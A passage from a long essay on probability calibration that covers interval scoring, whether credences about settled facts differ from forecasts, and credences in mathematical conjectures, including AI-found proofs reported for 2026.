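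They also question whether ranges measure confidence at all. In one experiment, people who rated themselves as more confident were more willing to bet on their guess (a correlation of 0.28), but the width of a person's 90% range had almost no relation to betting (−0.05). The experiment asked about upcoming games and other people's preferences, so trivia might give different results. Someone who only wants a range that contains the truth may also not care whether the person who gave it feels any humbler.

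### Scoring a range

The surprise rate is easy to cheat. Asked for ten 90% ranges, a person could give nine that run from zero to a trillion and one that is obviously wrong, and be perfectly calibrated. The *interval score* prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. If α is the intended share of misses, which is 0.1 for a 90% range, then

Interval score = (high − low) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the truth)

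The distance is zero if the range contains the truth, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, 2/α is 20. Mozart was born in 1756. A woman who says 1760–1780 gets 20 for the width and 20 × 4 for missing by four years, so her score is 100. A man who says 1700–1800 includes the right year, but he also scores 100 because his range is 100 years wide. Someone who says 1740–1780 would do better than both, with a score of 40.

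The rule is proper, so an honest 90% range gets the best expected score. Suppose the woman considers raising her upper figure by a year. She certainly loses 1 point by doing so, but she saves 20 if the truth lies further up. She should therefore keep raising the figure while she thinks there is more than a 1 in 20 chance that the truth lies above it, and stop when that chance is 5%. By the same reasoning, she should leave 5% below the range. Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, developed proper rules for full probability distributions over a quantity.

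One drawback is that the score depends on the units and the size of the answer. In a test on national populations, the answers for China and India could determine who wins.

In the discussion under the essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, its author points out that most studies of ranges don't seem to reward people for honest answers. This worry is reasonable, especially if people prefer to be informative. But Pickhardt and Wallace offered course credit and gave feedback from a scoring rule, and neither changed the number of surprises. Soll and colleagues paid bonuses under a proper rule and still found overconfidence.

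### Matters of degree

The difficulty of aligning advanced AI is a quantity, like the length of the Nile, and could be measured very roughly in years of work by skilled researchers. But people tend to turn it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether current methods are good enough.

A yes-or-no question loses a lot of information. Suppose two people both put 0.3 on current methods being good enough. One thinks that if they fall short, another 100 researcher-years would make up the difference, and the other thinks it would take 100,000. They would plan very differently despite giving the same answer. A yes-or-no question also ignores how far off people are. If someone puts 0.9 on the problem needing less than 1,000 researcher-years, they get the same Brier score whether it needs 1,001 or a million. Graham Oddie found this fault with the scoring of guesses about Suriname's flag, and a range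 with an interval score avoids it. However, a developer deciding whether to release a system trained with one particular method may need to know only whether that method is good enough.

The experiments suggest that just asking people for a 90% range would be a mistake. It would be better to ask for the probability that the problem needs more than 100 researcher-years, then more than 1,000, then more than 10,000. Each of these is a yes-or-no question with its own credence, and together the credences show roughly where a person thinks the answer lies. The thresholds could influence the answers, particularly when nobody knows the truth, so it would be sensible to vary them between people.

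The possibility that no amount of work would be enough needs a separate question. Someone who gives it even a 6% chance can't set an upper limit for a 90% range that leaves 5% on each side, because any finite number of researcher-years would leave at least 6% above it.

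## Settled facts compared with future events

Someone might accept a 70% chance of rain tomorrow but think it makes no sense to be 70% sure that Hyderabad is larger than Islamabad. If that distinction is sound, whether the answer already exists should make some difference to a credence. The simplest way to test this is to compare questions that differ only in whether the answer already exists.

### The covered coin

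Suppose a man is about to toss a fair coin and asks for your credence that it will land heads. You say 0.5. He tosses it, covers it before either of you sees it, and asks again. The chance of heads, in Lewis's sense, has changed from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. But you have learned nothing that favours heads or tails, so your credence should still be 0.5.

If you give a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, your Brier score will be 0.25 whether you answer before the toss or after it but before seeing the result. Saying 0.9 because the coin has already landed would worsen your average score to 0.41, the same as if you had said 0.9 before the toss. You would be right half the time, scoring 0.01, and wrong half the time, scoring 0.81. Likewise, a scratch card and a ticket for tonight's lottery are worth the same if they offer the same prize at the same odds, even though the scratch card's result was fixed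 when it was printed weeks ago.

Once the coin has landed, somebody can lift the man's hand and look. Before the toss, 0.5 is the best credence anyone can have without a machine that predicts how coins fall. Afterwards, a person who peeks can have a credence of 1 in the right answer. Because some people may have found out more about a settled fact than others, their credences about it can differ more in quality, which is nearly the opposite of what the doubter supposes.

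Outside such examples, events also tend to leave traces. If your neighbours support one of the teams in a match, silence from next door after the final whistle is evidence that their team lost, and you should change your credence in the result because of it. If you had been away and had no evidence of the result, the end of the match would have given you no reason to change your credence.

### Guessing before and after

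People don't always treat settled and future events alike, even when the odds are the same. In 1970, Rothbart and Snyder gave undergraduates ten pennies to bet on their guess about the roll of a die. Some bet before throwing the die, and others after throwing it but before seeing the result. Robinson, Rowley and colleagues (2006), in *Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Relative Ignorance*, report that the median bet was five pennies before the throw and three after it. The students who guessed before the throw were also more confident of being right, although everyone had the same chance. Rothbart and Snyder attributed this to magical thinking, as if a guess could influence a die not yet thrown.

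A belief in magic is less likely to explain the results of an experiment with share prices. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) offered 184 people a choice of two bets on a stock picked at random from the newspaper. They could win $5 by guessing whether it would go up or down tomorrow, or whether it had gone up or down yesterday, without checking. Two-thirds preferred to bet on tomorrow. Heath and Tversky think that people dislike betting when they feel ignorant, and that they feel more ignorant about something that others already know. Unlike a guess about tomorrow, a guess about yesterday can also be wrong as soon as someone makes it. In a similar experiment, Chow and Sarin (2002) found that people bet more when nobody knew the odds than when the experimenter did.

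A preference for one bet over another doesn't necessarily show a difference in credence. Heath and Tversky had 55 students answer four-choice trivia questions and say how confident they were. The students then chose between betting on their answer and entering a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. They tended to choose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and their own answer when it was higher, even though both bets were equally likely to win by their own estimate. So the people who avoided betting on yesterday's stock may have thought they were just as likely to be right about it. That explanation doesn't cover Rothbart and Snyder's students, because their stated confidence differed as well as their bets.

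Young children show a different pattern. Robinson and colleagues asked 4- to 6-year-olds to mark where a block might come out when there were two possible doors. The children more often marked both doors if it was still undetermined which one the block would use, and more often marked only one if the block was already hidden behind a door, although they had no idea which. Robinson and colleagues tested 61 children in this experiment and another 110 in two similar ones, in which the children put out food for an imaginary pet. The researchers had suggested that children find it demanding to keep their own ignorance in mind, so they settle for a single guess. The sensible response is to mark both doors in both cases, for the same reason that 0.5 is the right credence for both coins.

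### Trivia against forecasts

The coin example shows that credences about settled and future matters should be equally good when the evidence is equally good, but people may not be equally good at judging the two. Most real questions about the future differ from trivia in many ways besides timing, and psychologists disagreed for years about whether people's calibration on trivia is much evidence of their calibration on forecasts.

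Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an early study of forecasting, published by Fischhoff and Beyth in 1975. It asked 150 Israeli university students how likely they thought 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union were, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The students gave 1,921 probabilities before the events, and their calibration curve was remarkably close to the diagonal, apart from a dip at 0.7 and some errors at 0 and 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain this result, since the students were not experts on foreign affairs, had no experience of giving probabilities and answered in large classroom groups.

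A simpler possible explanation is luck, because there were only 15 events and each outcome determined whether about 128 answers counted as true or false. If Nixon's trips had gone slightly differently, the same credences could have produced a much worse calibration curve.

Researchers also have to record forecasts in advance, because people misremember what they predicted. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth report that people who learned the outcomes and then tried to recall their earlier probabilities seldom seemed to have been very surprised by what happened. A trivia test largely avoids this problem because the experimenter can score it at once.

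Another early comparison had a more obvious flaw. In 1974, Pitz asked 38 of his students about the populations of various countries and, a week before the final exam, about the grades they would get in his course. They were much better calibrated about their grades, which were still in the future. But Pitz had chosen the questions about populations to be hard and the ones about grades to be easy, so the difference may have had nothing to do with time.

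In *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, Ronis and Yates (1987) had the same people give probabilities for the winners of basketball games and for the answers to general-knowledge questions. On the general-knowledge questions, people were right more often and their probabilities were more accurate overall, but they were also more overconfident and worse calibrated.

Difficulty can't explain this result. Given the hard–easy effect, people should have been less overconfident on the general-knowledge questions, which they found easier. Although the basketball credences were better calibrated, the general-knowledge credences were closer to the truth.

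In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) report that people in Ronis and Yates's experiment claimed complete certainty in 25% of their responses to trivia but only 1.3% of their responses to basketball games. This difference helps to explain the overconfidence. Tannenbaum and colleagues also cite Wright and Wisudha (1982) and several other studies, including Carlson (1993), as finding more overconfidence on trivia than on future events.

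Results like these led some psychologists to argue that predicting an event uses different mental processes from judging whether your own knowledge is correct. If so, experiments with trivia would be a poor guide to decisions about the future. Fischhoff and MacGregor disagreed. In *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (1982), they found patterns in forecasts similar to those already seen with trivia. Wright and Ayton replied in 1986, and in 1987 they pointed out that most studies showing overconfidence had used general-knowledge questions.

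The two sides' findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because people could be less overconfident in forecasts than on trivia and still have a calibration curve of the same general shape. People can be overconfident in forecasts too. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments from 1990 in which people made more than 10,000 predictions about their own behaviour and that of others. They were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 points, as much as in many trivia experiments. In a 1972 study of share prices, Staël von Holstein asked people to divide their probability among five ranges of future prices. They put all of it on one range in only 40 of 7,896 forecasts, and 12 of those 40 were right.

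### Knowable and random

Tannenbaum and colleagues think the important difference is whether people see a question as knowable or random. They call the first kind of uncertainty *epistemic* and the second *aleatory*. Uncertainty about a trivia answer is nearly all epistemic and uncertainty about a coin toss is nearly all aleatory, but most questions seem to people like a mixture. This distinction is separate from the question's timing. Tomorrow's chess match and tomorrow's hand of poker are both in the future, but the winner of the chess match seems more knowable.

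Their hypothesis is that people give more extreme credences, closer to 0 or 1, when a question seems knowable, even if they think the evidence is equally strong. The paper expresses this in a formula:

odds = (strength of one side / strength of the other)^k

Suppose a woman thinks one team is twice as strong as another. If k is 1, her odds are 2 to 1 and her credence that the stronger team will win is 0.67. If k is 2, her odds are 4 to 1 and her credence is 0.80. If k is 0, she ignores the evidence and her credence is 0.5. So k measures how much a person's view of the evidence affects their credence, and the hypothesis is that k is larger for questions that seem knowable.

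In a preliminary experiment, some basketball fans read that Chicago would play Detroit on 21 March and gave Chicago, on average, a 72% chance of winning. Others read that the teams would play on three dates, including 21 March, and gave Chicago only a 63% chance in the same game. Seeing the game as one of several similar games probably made its result seem more random.

The first of the four main studies asked 150 fans about 28 games in the 2015 college basketball tournament before they were played. The fans also rated how knowable some of the results were. They were completely certain of 16% of the answers in the top quarter of knowability ratings and of none in the bottom quarter. People therefore disagreed about how knowable the same games were, and their credences differed accordingly.

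In the second study, 205 people each answered questions on six of 12 subjects. The questions they rated most knowable were about settled facts: the areas of Nevada and Wyoming, the sizes of two oceans, and the populations of Istanbul and Shanghai. Those they rated least knowable were about future soccer, American football and baseball matches. Average knowability ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with how extreme people's credences were. People claimed certainty in 43% of their answers about the oceans, but in at most 2% of their answers about each sport. Because the questions about settled facts also seemed more knowable, the study can't show whether time or knowability was responsible for the difference.

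The third study separates how knowable an answer seems from whether the event has already happened, because all of its questions were about the past. In it, 199 people judged whether one American city had been warmer than another, either on average over the previous year or on an arbitrarily selected day of that year. They rated the yearly averages as more knowable than the single days and gave credences about 5 points further from 50% for them. The value of k was 2.17 for the yearly averages and 1.53 for the single days.

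Part of that difference is reasonable. A city with a warmer climate is almost certain to have a higher average temperature, but it will sometimes be colder on a particular day. People who saw a bigger difference in knowability between the two kinds of question also tended to have a bigger difference in k, which is better evidence for the hypothesis. The correlation was only 0.24, so other things matter too. Even so, the study shows that people's credences about two settled matters can differ in the same way as their credences about trivia and sport.

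The last study tried to change how people saw the world by having 100 students predict whether an X or an O would appear next on a screen. Some read that they were looking for a pattern, and others that the order was random. All then judged which of two cities would be warmer on the following 1 July. The pattern group gave credences about 3 points more extreme. This is the weakest of the four results, because the difference was less than twice its standard error and the two groups barely differed in how knowable they said the weather was.

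Tannenbaum and colleagues also calculated how these differences affected people's scores in three of the studies. Seeing a question as knowable made no reliable difference to how often people favoured the right answer, or to their Brier scores. It made their calibration worse and their discrimination better. In the second study, for example, the calibration term was 0.020 for the quarter of answers with the highest knowability ratings and 0.006 for the quarter with the lowest, while the discrimination terms were 0.059 and 0.025. (The quarters contain different questions, but the pattern held when the researchers compared answers to the same question.)

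More extreme credences have this effect because they separate the answers people favour strongly from those they favour weakly. They also do more harm when people are already overconfident. Seeing a question as knowable usually helped on easy questions, where people tend to be underconfident, and usually hurt on hard ones.

The paper offers two explanations for why people give extreme credences on knowable questions. The first is that people judge a fact by what they remember and forget that their memory could be wrong, whereas with a random event they think to allow for surprises. The second, which the paper presents as a conjecture, is that people know the statement is either true or false and so move their credences towards 0 or 1. An intermediate number feels natural for a roulette wheel because the chance itself is somewhere in between. If the conjecture is right, the doubter's intuition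 about settled facts is one cause of overconfidence on trivia.

### Half a million forecasts

The largest study of calibration on future events comes from a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. One question was whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. On average, forecasters gave a probability of 65.4% to the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about 2 percentage points.

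Forecasters did worse when they were certain. About 8% of forecasts put 100% on one outcome, and those outcomes happened 84% of the time, close to the 80% typical of trivia answers people are certain about. Forecasts of 95% came true more often, 90% of the time. The extreme forecasts were especially unreliable when people made them soon after a question opened.

The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams, and gave some people in each group an hour of training in probability. Those who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 points, compared with 0.7 points for those in teams with training. The benefit of training lasted all year. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise had little to do with how accurate or well calibrated they were.

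Confidence and accuracy also rose as a question's closing date approached, and the average Brier score on the last day was 0.10. Forecasters could update their answers at any time, so they benefited from news that arrived while the question was open. Waiting doesn't help someone who is unsure about a settled fact, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur, unless they look it up.

A large difference between the tournament and a trivia test is that the forecasters could look things up. Most spent several hours a week on research, while people in trivia experiments generally have to rely on memory. The forecasters were also unusually well educated and received regular scores. Such feedback can affect calibration in theory as well as in practice. *A subjectivist view of calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems on when a coherent person should expect to be calibrated, and considers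 the case where the person knows how their earlier judgments turned out. But Moore and colleagues found that the forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and that those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. They admit that they found few clues in their data to why the forecasters did so well.

Questions about settled facts can have these advantages too. An experimenter could let people research historical questions for weeks while keeping the answers hidden, and could reveal them one at a time.

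### Who chose the questions

Moore and colleagues contrast the tournament's result with the 9 points of overconfidence in Juslin and colleagues' review of trivia experiments. But that figure was for selected questions. Overconfidence on randomly drawn questions was 1 point, slightly better than the tournament's result. The table lists these figures with the textbook's and one that Moore and colleagues take from Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts.

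| Questions | Timing | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia selected by researchers | Settled | 9 points |
| Trivia drawn at random | Settled | 1 point |
| Tournament, all forecasters | Future | 2 points |
| Tournament, alone and untrained | Future | 4 points |
| Tetlock's political experts | Future | 12 points |
| People's own and others' behaviour | Future | 10–15 points |

These studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the differences within each kind of question are much larger than any consistent difference between the two kinds. Tetlock's results alone vary just as widely. His experts were overconfident by more than 20 points when predicting long-term outcomes in their own fields, but by about 3 points when predicting short-term outcomes in other fields.

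The table also suggests another reason why people often look more overconfident on trivia. Quiz writers know the answers and can choose questions because the answers are surprising, as in the example of Leverkusen and Essen. The agency picked hard questions for its tournament and avoided events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. It could have favoured dramatic events that rarely happen, but it couldn't choose questions for their surprising answers because it didn't yet know the answers. Ronis and Yates couldn't choose basketball games that way either, so the choice of questions may account for some of the difference they found.

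People were not clearly overconfident on randomly drawn trivia, even though those questions are just as knowable as the ones in an ordinary quiz. This suggests that seeing a question as knowable is not the main cause of overconfidence. Perceived knowability does seem to make credences more extreme, but how the questions are chosen probably has more effect on whether people are overconfident.

In Fischhoff and Slovic's experiment with share prices, participants thought they were forecasting, but the answers were already settled. They were about as overconfident as people are on a hard trivia quiz. So when someone claims to be 90% sure of something, it is more useful to ask who chose the question, and whether that person knew the answer, than whether the event has already happened.

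## Credences in mathematical statements

Every answer discussed so far could have been different. Essen might have stayed a village, and Nixon might never have met Mao. A doubter can therefore accept that a credence about such a matter at least describes how things might have gone. But mathematical facts could not have been different. If the millionth digit of π after the decimal point is not a 7, it never could have been, so a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 doesn't seem to describe anything.

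Probability theory seems to support the doubter. Under its rules, a person's credence in a conclusion can't be lower than their credence in the premises it follows from. The digits of π all follow from the basic axioms of mathematics, so anyone who is certain of the axioms has to be certain of every digit. To be coherent, they must give "the millionth digit is a 7" a credence of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Coherence was a much weaker requirement for the sizes of Islamabad and Hyderabad, where nearly any credence met it.

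### Betting on a distant digit

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of degrees of belief, raised this problem in 1967. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory fully, the person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year with a version of the theory for people with limited time. In his version, something is possible for a person as long as they don't know it's false, and they can know the axioms without knowing everything that follows from them. Working out a consequence then counts as learning something, much like lifting the man's hand to look at the covered coin.

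Hacking's version still rules out some credences. Suppose a woman hasn't computed the millionth digit but knows that it is exactly one of the ten digits. Her ten credences must then add up to 1. If she gave each digit 0.2, she would pay $2 for ten tickets, exactly one of which pays $1, and the seller could make $1 without computing anything. Giving each digit 0.1 avoids this loss.

One objection is that Hacking makes coherence too easy. Someone who has never tried to divide 51 by 3 could have a credence of 0.7 that 51 is prime without breaking any of his rules. That seems right, but we can also judge credences by their accuracy. This one is far from the truth, with a Brier score of 0.49, and a few seconds of arithmetic would have improved it.

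Suppose the woman gives a credence of 0.1 to "this digit is a 7" for 1,000 digits she hasn't computed. If 100 of them are sevens, she scores 0.81 on each of those and 0.01 on each of the other 900, for an average of 0.09. The table compares her with people who used other credences, also assuming 100 sevens. The uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.09 for everyone.

| Credence in "this digit is a 7" | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
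|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 every time | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 0, after computing the digit | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The real digits behave much like this. The first 1,000 after the decimal point include 95 sevens, so assigning a probability of 0.1 to a seven at every position would have given a mean Brier score of 0.086.

Her score of 0.09 shows that she knew how common sevens are but knew nothing about any particular digit. The perfect score shows that somebody ran a computation, but it doesn't measure how well that person judges uncertainty, just as a perfect score on a trivia test means little if the person had an encyclopedia. So 0.1 is the best credence for someone who can't compute the digits, though it would be a poor one for someone who can. Both scores are better than a credence of 0.5 would earn, even though none of the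 digits could have been different.

A credence in a single general statement can't be explained as a frequency, as her 0.1 might be if she is really betting on a long series of digits. Kurt Gödel gave an example that is also about π: for every n above 1, at least one digit between the nth place and the n²th is not 0. You can check this by hand up to n = 5. For it to fail at n = 6, π would need 29 zeros in a row, and for larger n it would need far more. If the digits continue to behave like random ones, the probability of any failure is around 1 in 10²⁹. So we can have good reason to be nearly certain of a general statement before anyone proves it, though this credence is only as good as the assumption about the digits.

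Computer scientists have tried to build a theory of such credences. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy and Appel (2016) consider a reasoner with limited computing power who is uncertain about the answer to a problem too hard to solve exactly. They treat the answer as a random quantity with an expected value, and study the best estimates of it that a fast algorithm can make. The woman's 0.1 is an informal version of the same idea.

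### Whether it is true and when someone will prove it

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann gave something like a credence in what became the Riemann hypothesis. He had found a pattern in the points where a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers equals zero, and he wrote that it was "very probable" that all the points fit the pattern. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Riemann's words and adds a story about predicting when AI would prove the hypothesis. At a dinner on 19 November 2026, someone asked Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He told them not to be sure of such things any more, and woke up the next morning to news of the proof.

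Riemann asked whether the hypothesis was true, and the dinner guest asked when someone would prove it. A person could have answered one question very well and the other very badly. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a mathematician put 0.98 on the hypothesis being true and 0.02 on someone proving it by the end of the year. If someone did prove it that year, her Brier score would be 0.0004 on the first question and 0.96 on the second.

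Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold need an event that decides each question, so they mostly ask whether a statement will be proved by a given date. Only true statements can be proved, so a person's credence that a statement will be proved by 2030 sets a minimum for their credence that it is true. This minimum is usually too low to be useful. Because these questions are about future events, a forecaster's record on them is better evidence of how well they judge the pace of research than of how well they judge mathematics.

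Forecasts of when mathematical questions will be settled have a poor record so far. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, describes several, most of them about P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it can't (P ≠ NP). In 2010, *New Scientist* used the history of 18 solved conjectures to estimate a roughly 50% probability that someone would settle the question by 2024. It was still open in late November 2026, though a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens.

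In 2012, Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had solved 60. In their best model, every open conjecture had a 1% chance of being solved each year, regardless of its age. At that rate, the probability of P versus NP being solved within *New Scientist*'s 14 years would have been about 13%. They warned that they had too little data, and that the pace of mathematics varied too much, to draw a meaningful conclusion.

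Lipton and his co-author, Ken Regan, compare this model with a rule based only on a conjecture's age. If you encounter a conjecture at a random moment while it is open, there is a 50% chance that it will stay open for another one-third to three times its present age. In 2019, when the Riemann hypothesis was 160 years old, the age rule gave it about a 4% chance of being resolved within seven years, and the 1% model gave it about 7%. Neither accounted for AI. Ryan Krusinga, a respondent to a poll published that year, predicted that artificial mathematicians would help settle P versus NP sooner than people expected.

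### What experts said in advance

That poll is one of three that the computer scientist William Gasarch has run. His *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* gives the results of all three. The last column of the table below leaves out everyone who didn't choose a side.

| Poll | Voted P ≠ NP | Voted P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
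| 2019 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

Gasarch reports that support for P ≠ NP rose from 61% of all respondents in 2002 to 88% in 2019, but opinion hardly changed among people who chose a side. In 2002, another 22% said that they didn't know, while the online form he used in 2019 offered only yes or no.

The percentages are also shares of people, not credences. If every respondent had a credence of 0.6 that P ≠ NP, all of them would vote for it and the poll would show 100%. Gasarch does say in words how confident people were. Among those known to have thought seriously about P versus NP, 99% voted for P ≠ NP, and they were confident. In the same group, 62% said computers can't factor large numbers quickly and 31% said they can, but they weren't confident.

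Two people voted that P = NP and also that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of harder problem classes, doesn't collapse into one. These answers can't both be right, because the hierarchy does collapse if P = NP. Gasarch thought the two voters were confused. Under Hacking's version of the theory, their answers are excusable only if they didn't know how the two statements are related. Others said they were much less confident in a stronger statement about hard problems than in P ≠ NP. This is coherent, because the stronger statement implies the weaker one.

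Numerical credences from experts are rarer. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a list of his in 2019, after circulating it the year before. Lipton reports that Williams gave 80% to P ≠ NP and even odds that two classes of simple circuits, NC¹ and TC⁰, are equal. Fortnow (2018) writes in *NP is Hard* that the remaining 20% for P = NP is nearly 20 points too high. He was even more surprised that Williams gave 80% to the equality of two much larger classes, NEXP and coNEXP.

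No one can score the disagreement about P versus NP yet, but in October 2026 AI models settled a related question on which Williams had been in the minority. The question is how long it takes to find a setting of n switches that satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), no method does much better when the conditions can be long. According to a weaker hypothesis, ETH, the time needed still grows exponentially when each condition mentions at most three switches. OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. Since SETH implies ETH, both are false.

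In an interview in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, Peterman asked Williams whether he believed SETH. Williams said he was on record as not believing it, because other problems of the same kind had turned out to have shortcuts. His argument was reasonable, and he was right. But he also said that SETH's truth was almost irrelevant to him by then, because assuming it was false gave him good ideas. An expert's stated belief can therefore be partly a research strategy, which makes it a less reliable guide to their credence. Williams also recalls Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose SETH, stressing that its proposers had deliberately not called it a conjecture. So it would be unfair to count its failure as a confident prediction that went wrong.

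The refutation of ETH also shows that experience is sometimes weak evidence about a general mathematical statement. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large. Decades of experience with real problems could therefore have fitted ETH perfectly without being evidence for or against it.

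### What the answers of 2026 looked like

Mathematical answers can be checked unusually reliably, because a computer can check a proof line by line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean, that the files compiled, that they proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. These checks allowed people to be almost certain of the result before anyone understood why it was true.

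The Riemann hypothesis was settled as most mathematicians expected, but the question of how fast multiplication can be done was not. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, reduced this to about n log n steps, which Schönhage and Strassen had conjectured in 1971 to be achievable. In an October 2026 note, David Harvey described n log n as widely believed to be the best possible. *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2025) had given some evidence for this by showing that multiplication needs n log n steps if another basic task, swapping the rows and columns of a table, is as slow as it seems.

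On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a method that takes slightly fewer than n log n steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the improvement as replacing log n with its 0.9999999999999th power, though the number of nines is approximate. A specialist who had put 0.95 on n log n being optimal would have had good support for that credence, but would have been nearly as far from the truth as possible, like the student who was confident that Islamabad was larger.

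The multiplication result was one of 372 that OpenAI released that day. Aaronson also picks out a proof that random choices don't help a computer with very little memory (L = BPL), which nobody had seriously doubted. Another proof was of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain approximate solutions are hard to find. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for years and never doubted it, while many of her colleagues did. The release also included an answer to the unitary synthesis problem, a question about quantum computers, and it was the opposite of what most experts expected.

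More answers followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports proofs by both Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. OpenAI then found that the *exponent of matrix multiplication*, ω, is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and ω can't be less than 2 because each table contains n² numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω = 2.

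| Statement | Expert opinion beforehand | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Believed | True |
| L = BPL | Believed | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | Believed | True |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Divided | True |
| n log n steps are optimal for multiplication | Believed | False |
| ω = 2 | Believed, often with great confidence | False |
| Unitary synthesis is impossible in general | Believed | False |

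Aaronson had been sceptical that ω = 2 because he saw no strong argument for it, though he had no strong argument against it either. That is a good reason for a credence near 0.5. A credence of 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25 on the question, while a colleague's credence of 0.99 would get 0.98. But Aaronson told this story after learning the answer, so hindsight may have affected his account.

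### Why the settled conjectures are a biased sample

The table is a biased sample, so it doesn't show that experts are right half the time. Aaronson chose results that he found important or shocking, and a surprising answer is more likely to be both. Even if the Riemann hypothesis and the multiplication bound were the only two examples, they wouldn't give a hit rate of 50%, because a pair chosen to include one case where experts were right and one where they were wrong will always split evenly. The pair does show that wide agreement among mathematicians can be justified in one case and mistaken in another. Estimating how often it is mistaken would take a list of conjectures drawn up before the answers were known.

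Fortnow made a similar complaint in 2018. He said that people who argued that P might equal NP often pointed to past surprises in the field but ignored the vast majority of theorems, which had turned out as expected. He compared this to thinking your lottery ticket will win because other people's have. He also said that there had been no comparable surprises since the early 1990s. The refutation of ETH and the value of ω have weakened his second point, but the complaint about cherry-picking still applies, including to anyone who now cites the surprises of 2026 against P ≠ NP.

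A complete list of settled conjectures would still be biased, because some answers are easier to prove than others. Fortnow points out that showing a fast method exists takes only one method, while showing that none exists means ruling out infinitely many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts give a credence of 0.9 to each of 100 statements of the form "no faster method exists", and exactly 90 are true, so the experts are perfectly calibrated. Over the next decade, mathematicians refute 5 of the 10 false statements and prove 9 of the 90 true ones. Only 9 of the 14 settled statements (64%) are true, so the experts look badly overconfident, for much the same reason that the quiz writer's questions made the woman look overconfident about German cities.

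The bias can run the other way. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, a single nontrivial zero off the critical line would refute it, and a computer could have found one at any time. False statements that are easy to refute tend not to stay open for long. Old conjectures that are still open are therefore more likely to be true than newly proposed ones, and the long, so far unsuccessful search for a counterexample is part of the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis.

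Gasarch's 2019 poll raised the same problem for a single conjecture. He asked respondents to imagine that three eminent complexity theorists tell them someone has settled P versus NP, then rush off without saying which way. Of 89 people who believed that P ≠ NP, 72 kept that belief and 17 switched. Gasarch was surprised that so few switched, and said that he would have. Suppose your credence in P ≠ NP is 0.95, but you think that a proof tomorrow would be 20 times as likely if P = NP, because one clever algorithm would be enough. After the news, your odds are 0.95 to 0.05 × 20, so your credence should fall to about 0.49. Several respondents sensibly stayed with P ≠ NP because these particular theorists all believed it themselves. Fortnow said that the case might have been different if the visitors had worked on algorithms.

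An experimenter can avoid the bias by asking about mathematical statements that a computer is certain to settle. For example, she could draw 60-digit numbers at random, ask mathematicians how likely each is to have more than three prime factors, and then have a computer factor them all. Every question would be settled whether the statement was true or false, so the record would be as fair as one from randomly drawn trivia. However, it would only measure how well mathematicians judge calculations, and a mathematician could do that very well and still have been too sure of a conjecture such as ω = 2.

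## Settled facts that nobody yet knew

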